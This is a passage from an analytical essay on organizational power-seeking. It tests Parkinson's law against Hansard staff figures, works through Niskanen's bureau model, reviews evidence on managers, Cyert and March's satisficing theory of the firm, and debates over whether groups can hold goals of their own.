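Members of Parliament asked about these numbers repeatedly in the 1920s, and their questions and the answers are in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Parkinson seems to have got his date wrong. Hansard (1924) gives 3,569 as the staff on 1 February 1924, including messengers and charwomen, along with the same dockyard totals that Parkinson listed under 1928. The staff had fallen to 3,289 by January 1926 (Hansard, *Written Answers*, 1926) and to 3,154 by July 1927 (Hansard, 1927). In Hansard (1930), a member put it at 2,932 for 1929–30, and the minister did not dispute the figure. The staff therefore shrank by about 18% over a period in which Parkinson's rate would have increased it by about a third.

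How much the number of ships fell depends on which ships one counts. The navy's whole effective list went from 545 ships in March 1914 to 468 in October 1925, a drop of 14%, while the capital ships Parkinson counted fell by two-thirds.

A wider count of Admiralty staff includes officials at the dockyards and other bases. Hansard (1921) gives 5,321 before the First World War and 11,235 in June 1921, and Hansard (1925) gives 7,971 for March 1925. Parkinson gives 8,118 for 1935. If he was counting the same people, as the size of the number suggests, the staff grew by less than 2% in ten years. By 1954, after another world war, it had reached 33,788. The wish for subordinates is presumably about as strong in one decade as in the next, so it can't easily explain a staff that doubles around a war and shrinks afterwards, though it might explain why the staff never shrank back to its prewar size.

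In March 1924 the Admiralty attributed its larger staff to new duties under pension, insurance and compensation laws, about 250 people still dealing with business left over from the war, and 65 draughtsmen and others on loan from the dockyards to design cruisers (Hansard, 1924). It also pointed out that the naval staff hardly existed before 1914. By 1930 it gave nine reasons, including scientific research, the manufacture of torpedoes that contractors used to make, and extra accountants to look for savings. A 1931 newspaper article by Russell, in *"Bloated" Admiralty*, adds that under the 1914 organization, convoys did not start until more than two years into the war.

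Parkinson rejected new technology as the cause of the growth in officials because the number at the dockyards increased by only 40%, while the number in London increased by nearly 80%. That comparison is unfair if the London staff was too small in 1914, as ministers of both main parties later said it was.

A department that simply wanted to stay large would give the same reasons. The Press Association reported that a parliamentary committee had concluded, around the end of 1927, that the Admiralty could lose a substantial part of its staff without harm to the navy. But many of the new tasks were real, and growth that a new task requires isn't power-seeking. In 1929–30 the headquarters still had about 870 more people than before the war, and ambition could explain some of those posts, probably a minority.

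Politicians can also reverse such growth. A few weeks after Parkinson's article appeared, a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, what he would do about Parkinson's law. Butler answered that the non-industrial civil service had fallen by about 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955).

### Niskanen's bureau

The economist William Niskanen turned officials' self-interest into a mathematical model, first in a 1968 paper, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, and then in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He assumed that the head of a government office, or bureau, wants the largest budget he can get. Rather than selling its work by the unit, a bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a lump sum, which the legislature can only accept or reject, and only the bureau knows what the work really costs. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats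 don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that the bureau finds the largest program it can deliver for just under what the legislature thinks it is worth, and then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

Let Q be the amount of work the bureau does. Suppose the legislature would pay at most aQ − bQ² for it, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and the work costs at least cQ + dQ². The public gains most where the difference between the two is largest, at

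Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d)).

The bureau keeps expanding until the budget only just covers the cost. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² gives

Q = (a − c) / (b + d),

which is exactly twice as much.

If a = 10, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1, the best output is 2 units, which are worth 16 to the legislature and cost 8, a gain of 8. The bureau produces 4 units, which are worth 24 and cost 24, leaving no gain. The last two units cost 16 and are worth only 8, but an auditor would find no waste because the bureau does everything as cheaply as it can.

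A bureau doesn't always produce twice the best output, because the legislature's total payment peaks at Q = a/(2b), and a bureau that wants money has no reason to produce more than that. In the example the peak is at 5, and the bureau runs out of money before reaching it. In general, the bureau produces twice the best output only if a(b − d) is no greater than 2bc, which is always true when d is at least as large as b. If d = 0 in the example, so that every unit costs the same, the best output is 4 and the bureau stops at 5, a quarter too many. It collects 25 for work that costs 10, leaving 15 it can waste.

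Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, modelled the bargaining between officials and the legislature and found that officials who want the biggest possible budget don't necessarily produce too much. The outcome depends mainly on how the legislature behaves. In the example, a legislature that knew the true costs and could choose the quantity would order 2 units, even if the officials wanted to make 4.

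Niskanen later changed his mind about what officials maximize. According to a summary by the political scientist Adam Brown, he came to think it was the discretionary budget, the money left over once the bureau has paid for its output. In the example, this leftover is largest, at 8, when output is 2, the best amount for the public. Officials who maximize it would therefore run a bureau of the right size and spend the whole gain on their own comfort.

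Niskanen's original assumption was broader than selfishness. His list of what officials might want includes salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage, an office that is easy to run and an easier time making changes. He held that a larger budget helps with all of these, even for officials who care little about money and mainly want to make changes in the public interest. His argument is a form of instrumental convergence, because officials with different goals have the same reason to seek a larger budget.

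### Whether growth pays officials

Pay is the easiest item on Niskanen's list to check. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap tested it in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989) and described the test again in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). Using samples of American federal white-collar employees from 1980 and 1985, 15,000 people in 45 agencies, they asked whether salaries had risen faster in the agencies that had grown. They found a statistically significant link in only one of many tests. In that test, doubling an agency's size was associated with a 4.4% rise in salaries relative to an agency that didn't grow, and the link disappeared when they left out the Department of Defense.

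Civil service rules explain why. Federal white-collar employees share one national pay scale, and raises are usually the same percentage for everyone. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, and newcomers can enter at almost any grade, so an expanding agency may fill its new senior posts from outside. Pay across the government didn't follow growth either. Between 1949 and 1990, state and local government employment grew by 292% and federal civilian employment by 63%, yet the gap between federal and local wages hardly changed. Robert Young reached a similar view of officials' careers in *Budget Size and Bureaucratic Careers* (1991).

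These results concern ordinary employees more than the heads of agencies, whom Niskanen had in mind. But the heads don't obviously want more spending either. In surveys, members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of American career officials, preferred less spending than the public did in most broad areas, including those their own departments handled.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials want interesting work close to the center of power, rather than bigger budgets for their departments. This mostly means advising ministers on policy. In his account, running a benefits office with thousands of clerks is dull and things go wrong, so officials will reshape their departments into small, elite offices, move routine work to other bodies, and accept smaller budgets. This theory, called bureau-shaping,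 is based on self-interest as much as Niskanen's is, but it predicts that departments will shrink.

Dunleavy's account did not fit an apparent British example well. From 1988 the government moved much of the civil service's routine work into semi-independent bodies called Next Steps agencies. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the account against interviews with 77 retired and serving senior officials from four departments. None of the officials thought the initiative had come from the civil service. The prime minister wanted the change and backed Peter Kemp, the official who ran the program. Kemp recalled that the rest of Whitehall received the plan with "a dull thud". Over 80% of those interviewed thought the managerial part of the top official's job had grown since, and nobody thought the policy part had. One head of department,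 whose time on policy fell from about half to under 30%, welcomed the change.

Interviews are unreliable evidence of officials' motives, because few people tell a researcher that they reorganized a ministry to make their own work more pleasant. Marsh and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but took seriously the officials' claim that a sense of public service shaped what they did. Their evidence that some officials disliked the reform but went along with it is more persuasive than the officials' statements about their values, since a self-interested group with real control over its department would have resisted more.

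### Company managers

Managers of companies have a stronger motive to expand than officials do. Johnson and Libecap noted that salaries in large private firms rise as the firm grows. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers spend free cash flow on expansion. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to have this money, but managers would rather keep it, because a larger company gives them more to control, higher pay, and new posts to promote people into.

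Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which the price rises of the 1970s had left with large amounts of cash. The companies kept exploring for oil after the returns no longer justified it, and they bought unrelated businesses. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward stores, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric, a manufacturer. Jensen recommended debt as a remedy because interest payments force a company to pay out its cash.

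The link between executive pay and company size is well established. George Baker, Jensen and Kevin Murphy reported in *Compensation and Incentives* (1988) that a company 10% larger than another pays its chief executive about 3% more, which implies about 23% more at a company twice the size. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that the biggest companies compete for the most able managers, which would produce the same pattern, so the link doesn't prove that a manager gets richer by enlarging his own company. Mergers are a better test, because the same person often runs the company before and after. Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen found in *CEO Compensation and Bank Mergers* (2001) that the pay of American bank chief executives generally rose after a merger, even when the bank's share price fell.

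If managers want growth and shareholders hold them back, managers should expand when the restraint weakens. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Badly run companies often lose their managers through hostile takeovers, and in the 1980s many American states passed laws that made these takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two plants in the same place at the same time, one owned by a newly protected company and one not. A local boom or slump would affect both plants.

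The protected managers built fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones, and paid their workers more, especially the white-collar staff. Productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager wants a quiet life more than an empire, since opening a plant is hard work and closing one is unpleasant.

Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan have since objected, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016), that the laws can't have mattered much, because companies already had stronger defenses that their boards could adopt at will. If they are right, something else caused the differences between the plants, and the case that managers prefer a quiet life is weaker. Jensen's oil companies would not contradict that case, because a manager with a lot of spare cash may make acquisitions while a manager with an ordinary budget leaves things as they are.

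### What ambition leaves unexplained

Personal ambition seems to explain a good deal of growth where growth raises the pay of the people who decide on it, as in the bank mergers. It explains much less in government offices with fixed pay scales, and it does not reliably lead people to seek growth. Dunleavy's officials would give up staff for more interesting work, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's managers hold on to what they have. Keeping plants that the business no longer needs is a mild kind of power-seeking, but these managers want to avoid unpleasantness, which is very different from wanting to dominate.

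Ambition also doesn't explain the official who wants a bigger budget because he believes in the program. He and an ambitious official send the legislature the same request, but they should react differently to a proposal to keep the program going under different management. The Next Steps reform made this kind of change to British prisons, and officials at the Home Office, the ministry that ran them, opposed it. A senior employee of the new prison agency told Marsh and colleagues that the career officials worried about losing the jobs they used to rotate through there. The same person said that the officials had strong beliefs about how prisons ought to be run, and hated no longer being in a position to know better than anyone else.

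## A department store and the firm that settles for good enough

Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, and Jensen assumed that managers would rather expand than return cash to shareholders. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, doubted that organizations try to maximize anything. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they argued that a company aims for results that are good enough and looks hard for better ones mainly when it misses its targets. If they were right, a company may stop seeking more money or size long before it runs out of uses for them.

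They built on the work of Herbert Simon, a colleague at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Simon thought that people rarely have the information or the computing power to find the best option. They can instead search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop, which he called satisficing. One of his examples, which Gigerenzer (2022) recounts in *Satisficing*, is a chess player who looks for a move that clearly leads to a winning position, and so has to consider fewer than 100 moves instead of an estimated 10²⁴. Someone selling a house can satisfice by asking a high price and lowering it until somebody meets it. The seller's price is an aspiration level, meaning the result that a person or an organization treats as good enough.

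### Pricing to the cent

Cyert and March studied how one department of a large department store set its prices. In textbook economics, a store should raise a price until the next increase would lose more in sales than it gained per item. That requires knowing how customers would respond to each price, which the department didn't try to find out. For an ordinary item, the staff divided the cost by 0.6 and moved to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost $4.75 came to $7.92, so it sold for $7.95. If no other store in town had the item, they used the next price up on the schedule. When goods didn't sell, they took off about a third and moved down to a price ending in 85 cents.

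Cyert and March wrote these rules as a computer program and tested it on a random sample of 197 invoices. They gave the program each item's cost and type, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the store's price to the cent. It was correct for 188 items, or 95%. It also correctly predicted 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns.

The test shows that the department followed rules and that Cyert and March had understood them. It is weaker evidence that the department wasn't maximizing its profit. If a price rise of 1% always loses e% of sales, the most profitable price is the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). Dividing the cost by 0.6 is the same as multiplying it by about 1.67, which gives that price if e is 2.5. A store whose customers responded like that would have earned the highest possible profit on ordinary items, apart from rounding, without anyone calculating the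 best price.

The department's response to trouble is better evidence for the theory. It had targets for sales and average markup. While it met both, the staff carried on as usual. If sales lagged, they tried promotions and lower prices, and if the markup slipped, they pressed suppliers for a better deal. A maximizer would look for cheaper suppliers even while it was meeting both targets.

### A coalition without a common goal

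"People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," Cyert and March wrote in a passage that Gibbons (2019) quotes in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*. They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. The sales staff may want full warehouses and low prices, while the finance staff want neither. March called the executive a political broker, who keeps enough of these people in the coalition for the company to function.

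Brokers often promise policies instead of money in exchange for support. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance. Favoring strategy then becomes the school's goal, but only because the dean needed the votes. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their coalition than dealing with the outside world.

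Internal quarrels can both hinder and encourage a company's pursuit of power. Managers who spend their days settling them are badly placed to extend the company's power. But growth makes quarrels easier to settle, because a larger company has more posts, money and projects to share out, and nobody has to lose. A company might therefore expand even if nobody in it cared about size.

Cyert and March identified four mechanisms that make such a company work. They called the first the quasi-resolution of conflict, because the company only partly settles its members' disagreements. It gives each department its own target and deals with the targets one at a time. Morecroft (1981) points out in *System Dynamics* that dividing decisions this way works perfectly only if the targets don't conflict, which nobody can guarantee when the departments depend on each other. Loose targets help, because two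 departments that only need to do well enough conflict less often than two that each try to get the most.

The company also avoids uncertainty. Its managers prefer to react to figures they already have, such as last month's orders, instead of forecasting demand. Where they can, they make the outside world more predictable through long contracts or trade customs. If every store uses a similar markup, nobody has to guess what the others will charge. This part of the theory comes closest to instrumental convergence. Predictable suppliers and rivals would help a company meet almost any target, and it can make them more predictable by gaining some control over them, even if nobody involved wants control for its own sake.

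The third mechanism is search, which usually starts with a problem. Managers look first near the symptom and near what the company already does, and they stop when they find something that works. A store that is short of profit will press its suppliers before it considers buying one. Finally, the company learns, as its managers revise the targets, change which figures they watch, and look first where they found answers before.

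The mechanisms need some spare resources, which Cyert and March called organizational slack. Slack is the difference between what a company has and what it must pay to keep every group in the coalition. It can be wages higher than the staff would have accepted, generous dividends, or departments that grow without anyone checking whether the growth is profitable. It builds up in good years because people's demands rise more slowly than revenue, and in bad years the company can cut it without losing any group. Slack also affects the search for new options, as Augier (2009) notes in *Cyert March and the Carnegie School*. A company with plenty to spare isn't necessarily passive, because it can pay for projects that solve no urgent problem.

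### How the target moves

In the theory, a company's new target depends on its old target, its own recent result and the recent results of other firms. A simple version is a weighted average. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule is

new target = 0.5 × old target + 0.3 × own result + 0.2 × rivals' result.

Suppose that the old target was 100, the company achieved 110 and its rivals achieved 120. The new target is 50 + 33 + 24 = 107. If the company and its rivals then repeat their results every year, the target keeps rising:

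| Year | Target | Own result | Rivals' result | Next year's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | 110 | 120 | 110.5 |
| 3 | 110.5 | 110 | 120 | 112.25 |

The company beats its target in the first two years, so its managers have no reason to look for anything better. In the third year the same result falls short, and they start to search. If nothing changes, the target approaches 114, where the rule leaves it unchanged (0.5 × 114 + 33 + 24 = 114), and the company misses it every year.

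For any steady results, the target settles at 0.6 times the company's own result plus 0.4 times its rivals' result, so the company can stay satisfied only if it does at least as well as they do. If the weight on rivals were zero, the target would drift to whatever the company was already achieving, and the company would be satisfied. Success raises the target towards the company's own result, but only comparison with stronger rivals can push it above that.

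Settling for good enough can limit power-seeking. If all the firms in an industry do equally well and their results hold steady, they all meet their targets and stop searching for improvements. Omohundro's chess robot never reaches that point, because more money always buys it another tutor. But when one firm trails, its managers look for improvements, and if they overshoot, the firm that used to lead becomes the one that trails. Two firms could keep overtaking each other for as long as there were improvements to find, even if neither ever wanted more than a good enough result. The rule slows power-seeking and sometimes stops it, but it doesn't set a maximum size.

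Targets can also become less demanding. Morecroft works through a model that the engineer Jay Forrester based on an electronics manufacturer. The company in the model orders new equipment only when customers wait longer for delivery than a target time. That target is a weighted average of a fixed goal and the company's past delivery times. Suppose the goal is two months, customers have long been waiting four, and the weights are equal. The target is then three months, so the delay looks a third too long when it is twice management's goal. If the target depended only on past delivery times, it would drift to four months. The company would then see no shortage and stop expanding, even though the wait put off some customers.

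Another rule in the same model pushes the company to grow. The marketing department receives a fixed share of sales revenue and hires as many people as that will pay for, so more sales lead to more marketers, who bring in more orders. No rule in the model refers to the company's size. A company can grow this way without ambition or any reasoning about whether size is useful, as long as nobody reconsiders the budget rule.

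The comparison with rivals is less clearly free of evolved psychology, since people compare themselves with their neighbors too. In an experiment by Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues on competition between two firms, most participants settled for a satisfactory result and adjusted their aspirations when they couldn't reach them. So a company's habit of adjusting its targets may come from the people who set its budget. But even managers who don't care about status have a good reason to look at rivals, because rivals' results show what a company in that market can achieve.

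### What firms do above and below their targets

The organizational theorist Henrich Greve tested these ideas on American radio stations. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where he teaches, he wanted to know how a firm's performance affects its willingness to make risky changes. Switching formats, say from country music to news, is a large risk for a station because it may lose its listeners without attracting new ones. Greve found that stations whose audience exceeded their aspiration level became much less likely to switch.

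Greve then turned to Japanese shipbuilders, which are larger and older. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003), he argued that a firm spends more on research when it is doing badly, because it has a problem to solve, and also when it has resources to spare. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, lists this among several studies that found that firms tend to raise their research spending relative to their size when they fall below their aspirations and reduce it when they exceed them.

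Greve concludes in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* that organizations performing above their target are quick to cut back on change, while those below it are slow to increase it. This suggests that satisfaction discourages change more reliably than disappointment prompts it.

Research spending and radio formats are only loosely related to power. The growth of factories and equipment, which Greve studied in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003), is more closely related. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) examined when shipbuilders expanded their factories. Researchers had disagreed about whether managers who miss a target take more risks to repair the shortfall or fewer because they see it as a threat to the firm's survival. Audia and Greve found that small shipbuilders below their aspiration level expanded less, while large ones expanded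 as much as before or more. Missing a target therefore seems to make a company bigger mainly when it is already big enough to survive a mistake. This fits Carlsmith's point that behavior depends on abilities and circumstances as well as goals.

All of these tests have a weakness, because researchers rarely see a company's actual targets. They estimate them from the company's past results and those of similar firms, often choosing the weights that fit the data best, which biases the tests somewhat in the theory's favor. A company can also beat its own past while trailing its rivals, and combining the two comparisons into one average hides that conflict. *Contradictory Yet Coherent?*, by Lucas, Knoben and Meeus, therefore examines how research spending changes when the two comparisons conflict.

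### Whether competition forces firms to maximize

Many economists would answer Cyert and March by pointing to competition. If one store settles for good enough and another finds the best price, the second should take the first one's customers, so the surviving firms will behave like maximizers whatever their managers intend. According to *Reflections on Cyert and March* (2008), economists have adopted the theory's ideas slowly, with hesitations and qualifications.

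The economist Fritz Machlup defended the older theory differently in *Theories of the Firm* (1967). He argued that economists used the profit-maximizing firm to predict how prices and output across an industry would change after, say, a rise in wages, and had never meant it to describe a real company. For that purpose, it didn't matter how any one store set its prices. This is a reasonable defense of the textbook theory, but it leaves open what real companies do with the freedom they have, which is the question that matters for power-seeking.

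Used-car dealers are a good test because they face plenty of competition. Gigerenzer describes a study of online car prices in Germany, where almost all the dealers followed Simon's method. They started with a high price and lowered it by a set amount at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could therefore have different prices if one had been there longer. A standard model of competing firms matched the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but only the dealers' rule predicted how the price of a particular car would change. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut their prices sooner. Competition had not eliminated the rule, but it seems to have influenced the numbers dealers used in it.

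It is also hard to tell a satisficer from a maximizer. Simon showed that a perfectly rational house seller who knows what offers to expect should set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it. The rational seller changes that minimum when the prospects for future offers change, while a company that follows Cyert and March's rule changes its target in response to its own past results and those of its rivals. Greve's stations and shipbuilders seem closer to that company, although a maximizer could also use past results to predict future ones.

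Competition doesn't always reward the pursuit of profit either. *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* discusses the benefits of hiring managers with aims other than profit. Suppose a market has only two producers, and one hires a manager who cares about sales as well as profit. The other producer expects him to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output to keep the price from collapsing. The first company can then make more profit than if its manager had cared only about profit. This works only when there are few competitors and they know something about each other's managers. Where it works, competition favors companies that want to be large.

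The two theories disagree most about a company that has already beaten its rivals. Competition no longer forces it to expand, and by Cyert and March's rule, a leader with steady results should be satisfied, because its target settles below what it already achieves. A maximizer would keep expanding for as long as expansion was profitable. The prediction is less clear-cut because a dominant company usually has a lot of slack, or spare resources, which it can spend on new ventures. But if dominant companies generally kept taking over new markets long after beating their rivals, a theory in which companies settle for good enough would have difficulty explaining it.

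## Whether a group can have goals its members do not hold

Some philosophers argue that an organization can hold judgments and goals of its own, contrary to Cyert and March's view that only individuals have goals. Their main evidence is a problem that arises when a group votes on several connected questions. If they are right, an organization could pursue money or influence without any member wanting it to.

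The law scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
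| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 1 thinks that both conditions for liability hold, while the other two judges each reject a different condition and therefore clear the defendant. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, since a majority affirms each condition and a majority denies the liability that follows from them. The defendant goes free if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the two conditions and then apply the law to the results, although nobody has changed an opinion.

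*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) gives a more extreme case. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition has two votes out of three. If a chairperson took a vote on each condition and then applied the agreed rule, the company would adopt a policy that all its members oppose.

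### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, as well as the claim "P and Q" and its denial. They looked for a rule that would turn the members' judgments into the group's judgments and meet three conditions:

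- The rule works whatever the members think, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- It counts everyone equally, so it makes no difference which members hold which opinions.
- It treats all claims alike. The group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit also required the group's judgments to be rational. For every claim, the group must accept either the claim or its denial, but not both, and it must accept whatever follows from the other things it accepts. They proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

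The judges' votes prove it for a group of three. Exactly two judges believe that the contract was valid, two believe that the defendant breached it, and two deny that both are true. A rule that counts judges equally and treats claims alike must therefore give all three claims the same answer. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court also contradicts itself, because rejecting the third claim means accepting that there was a valid contract and a breach. In a group with an even number of members, a single claim can cause the problem. When half of them accept P and half reject it, P and its denial have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

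A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss the options. One is to rely on members thinking alike. Suppose an odd number of members could stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are on one side and those who answer no are on the other. Majority voting would then always be consistent, and the group's judgments would match those of the person in the middle. The three judges can't line up like this, but the members of many boards and committees probably could. The theorem proves that a group's judgments can conflict, but not how often they do.

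Another option is to require a larger majority. A group deciding k questions stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. For the court's three questions, that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They are not unanimous on any of the questions, so the court could not reach a verdict.

A group can also let one person or a few people settle conflicts. List and Pettit think that company directors implicitly have this authority, although shareholders can revolt. Even a party whose work needed no expertise might therefore want a few leaders with the power to keep its decisions consistent, which is a reason for oligarchy that Michels did not give.

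The members can vote on the conditions first and accept whatever follows, as the court does when it applies the law to its findings. The judges could also restore consistency by keeping their majority view that the defendant isn't liable and finding that there was no valid contract, or no breach. Two of the three judges would disagree with each of these rulings, so a court that answers all three questions consistently must sometimes adopt a view that most of its judges reject.

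A group that votes only on what to do, never on its reasons, can still contradict itself, because old decisions serve as reasons for new ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members vote against cuts, the party must break a promise, overrule its members or borrow the money, and borrowing may conflict with another promise.

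### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is a group organized so that it holds goals and beliefs and acts on them as a unit. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes an agent as something that pursues a goal in varied circumstances, guided by some representation of those circumstances. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright can qualify, because it has to detect each bottle and adjust its movements to the bottle's size and position, but a sunflower that turns with the sun copes with too little variation. Consistency matters to Pettit's account of group agency because a group with contradictory judgments has no definite policy to act on.

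Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been in danger on a cliff. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for dealing with new situations.

In a group agent, members must knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. They needn't do it gladly, and Pettit includes workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. A person or procedure must then represent the group. If one person dictates, the group may be no more than an extension of that person. Members can instead work out a common position by voting on each issue, checking the result against earlier votes, and reconsidering when the two conflict. Because they can restore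 consistency in several ways, their individual opinions don't determine the outcome. Pettit therefore describes such groups as having minds of their own. These groups can also make commitments, since a promise made through the proper procedure binds the group and not only the person who announces it.

The philosopher Peter French had reached a similar conclusion by another route. In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), he argued that a company can be morally responsible for what it does because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of posts and levels that determines who may decide what, and a set of rules, mostly found in company policy, by which people recognize a decision as the company's own. French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting to join, but if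 the vote follows the procedure and fits company policy, French held that Gulf has joined for its own reasons. His account explains how a decision becomes official, but official decisions could still match what the executives personally think. List and Pettit's theorem shows that sometimes the two can't match on every point.

Both accounts explain how an organization's goals can outlast its members. People record the goals in a charter (the founding legal document), in policies and in past decisions, and newcomers accept these when they take up a post. Suppose that every member of the party that promised tax cuts in January had left by September. The promise would still be party policy until the newcomers withdrew it, even if none of them would have voted for it. For Pettit, a group agent's way of revising its goals and beliefs has to survive changes of personnel. An organization's goal can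 also change while many of its members stay, as happened when the polio foundation's headquarters replaced its goal and many volunteers remained.

### The case against corporate minds

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives a deflationary account of corporate beliefs and goals, one that makes sense of talk about them without supposing that the corporation has a mind. He starts from the same turnover of staff. Because the pattern of posts remains as people come and go, it is natural to credit the corporation with beliefs and goals that don't belong to the people in the posts. Some things have a function only because people accept that they do, as a banknote buys food only because shopkeepers accept it. Ludwig thinks company posts work this way too, except that the person who holds a post carries out its function by deliberately acting in that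 role. When a company signs a lease, the only signer is an officer, who intends to act as an officer and whose signature everyone else treats as binding the company.

Ludwig and Pettit disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Like Ludwig, Pettit holds that a group acts only through people who knowingly go along with it. The choice of description matters little for explaining the origins of power-seeking, since in Ludwig's version too, an officer can pursue growth because the role calls for it rather than from any private wish.

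A more damaging objection is that group agents are redundant, because what the members want and how they vote already explain everything a group's mind would explain. The philosopher Lars Moen is the main proponent of this objection. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), he asks whether group agency is just a fiction, and elsewhere he denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict or explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit don't take full account of members acting strategically.

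Suppose the three judges vote on the two conditions, and sincere votes would make the defendant liable. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but was not breached, so she believes that verdict would be wrong. She can prevent it by voting that the contract was invalid. The defendant is then not held liable, as most of the judges wanted, but the court has officially found that there was no valid contract, which two of its three judges think is false. Explaining the verdict by the court's belief about the contract would miss that Judge 2 voted against her own view to get the verdict she wanted. Any of the three employees could block the pay sacrifice in the same way.

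Strategic voting works only if members care more about the outcome than about answering each question honestly, and if they can guess how the others will vote. Many judges would think it improper. But people have the most reason to vote strategically when a decision affects their jobs or influence, so Moen's objection is probably strongest when the question is whether an organization should expand or close.

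In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects the claims that group agency is only a metaphor, that it really belongs to particular individuals, and that social theory can do without it. The last claim is the most important. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we have provisional grounds for believing in whatever our best theories can't do without, which is why we believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists treat firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List concludes that group agency is real, at least until better theories do without it.

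These examples show that treating some groups as agents is useful, but not that it is unavoidable. Nobody can follow the reasoning of every official in two superpowers, so treating each state as one player saves much work. Machlup defended the assumption that firms maximize profit on similar grounds of usefulness.

The philosopher Leo Townsend doubts that Pettit can consistently hold that group agents are neither redundant nor mysterious and that people make them. Townsend asks which people make them. This matters in the judges' example, because whoever decides whether the court votes on the conditions or on the verdict in effect decides the case. Some of a group's apparent independence from its members may be the influence of the people who designed its procedures.

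Many organization theorists share Cyert and March's doubts. Jensen and William Meckling wrote in 1976 that a firm is not an individual, and they treated it as a set of contracts among people. Herbert Simon noted in 1964 that it is hard to use the idea of an organizational goal without treating the organization as something beyond its members, but that few discussions of organizations manage without it. He found the goal in the constraints that a role places on the decision maker. Private motives may explain why someone takes a job as a purchasing manager, and the role explains why that person turns down a supplier who is over budget. On this view only individuals have goals, as Cyert and March wanted, but the goals they serve at work are separate from their private ones.

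### What follows for survival and growth

List and Pettit's argument shows that a group's judgments can depart from its members' views, but not that a group will want to survive or grow, because nothing in the theorem favors one conclusion over another. Suppose a charity has three trustees. The first thinks that the charity has achieved its purpose and that a charity should close once it has done so. The second agrees that it has achieved its purpose but sees no need to close. The third thinks that a successful charity should close, but that this one hasn't succeeded yet. Two of the three want the charity to stay open, but each reason for closing has majority support, so it closes if they vote on the reasons separately and accept the result.

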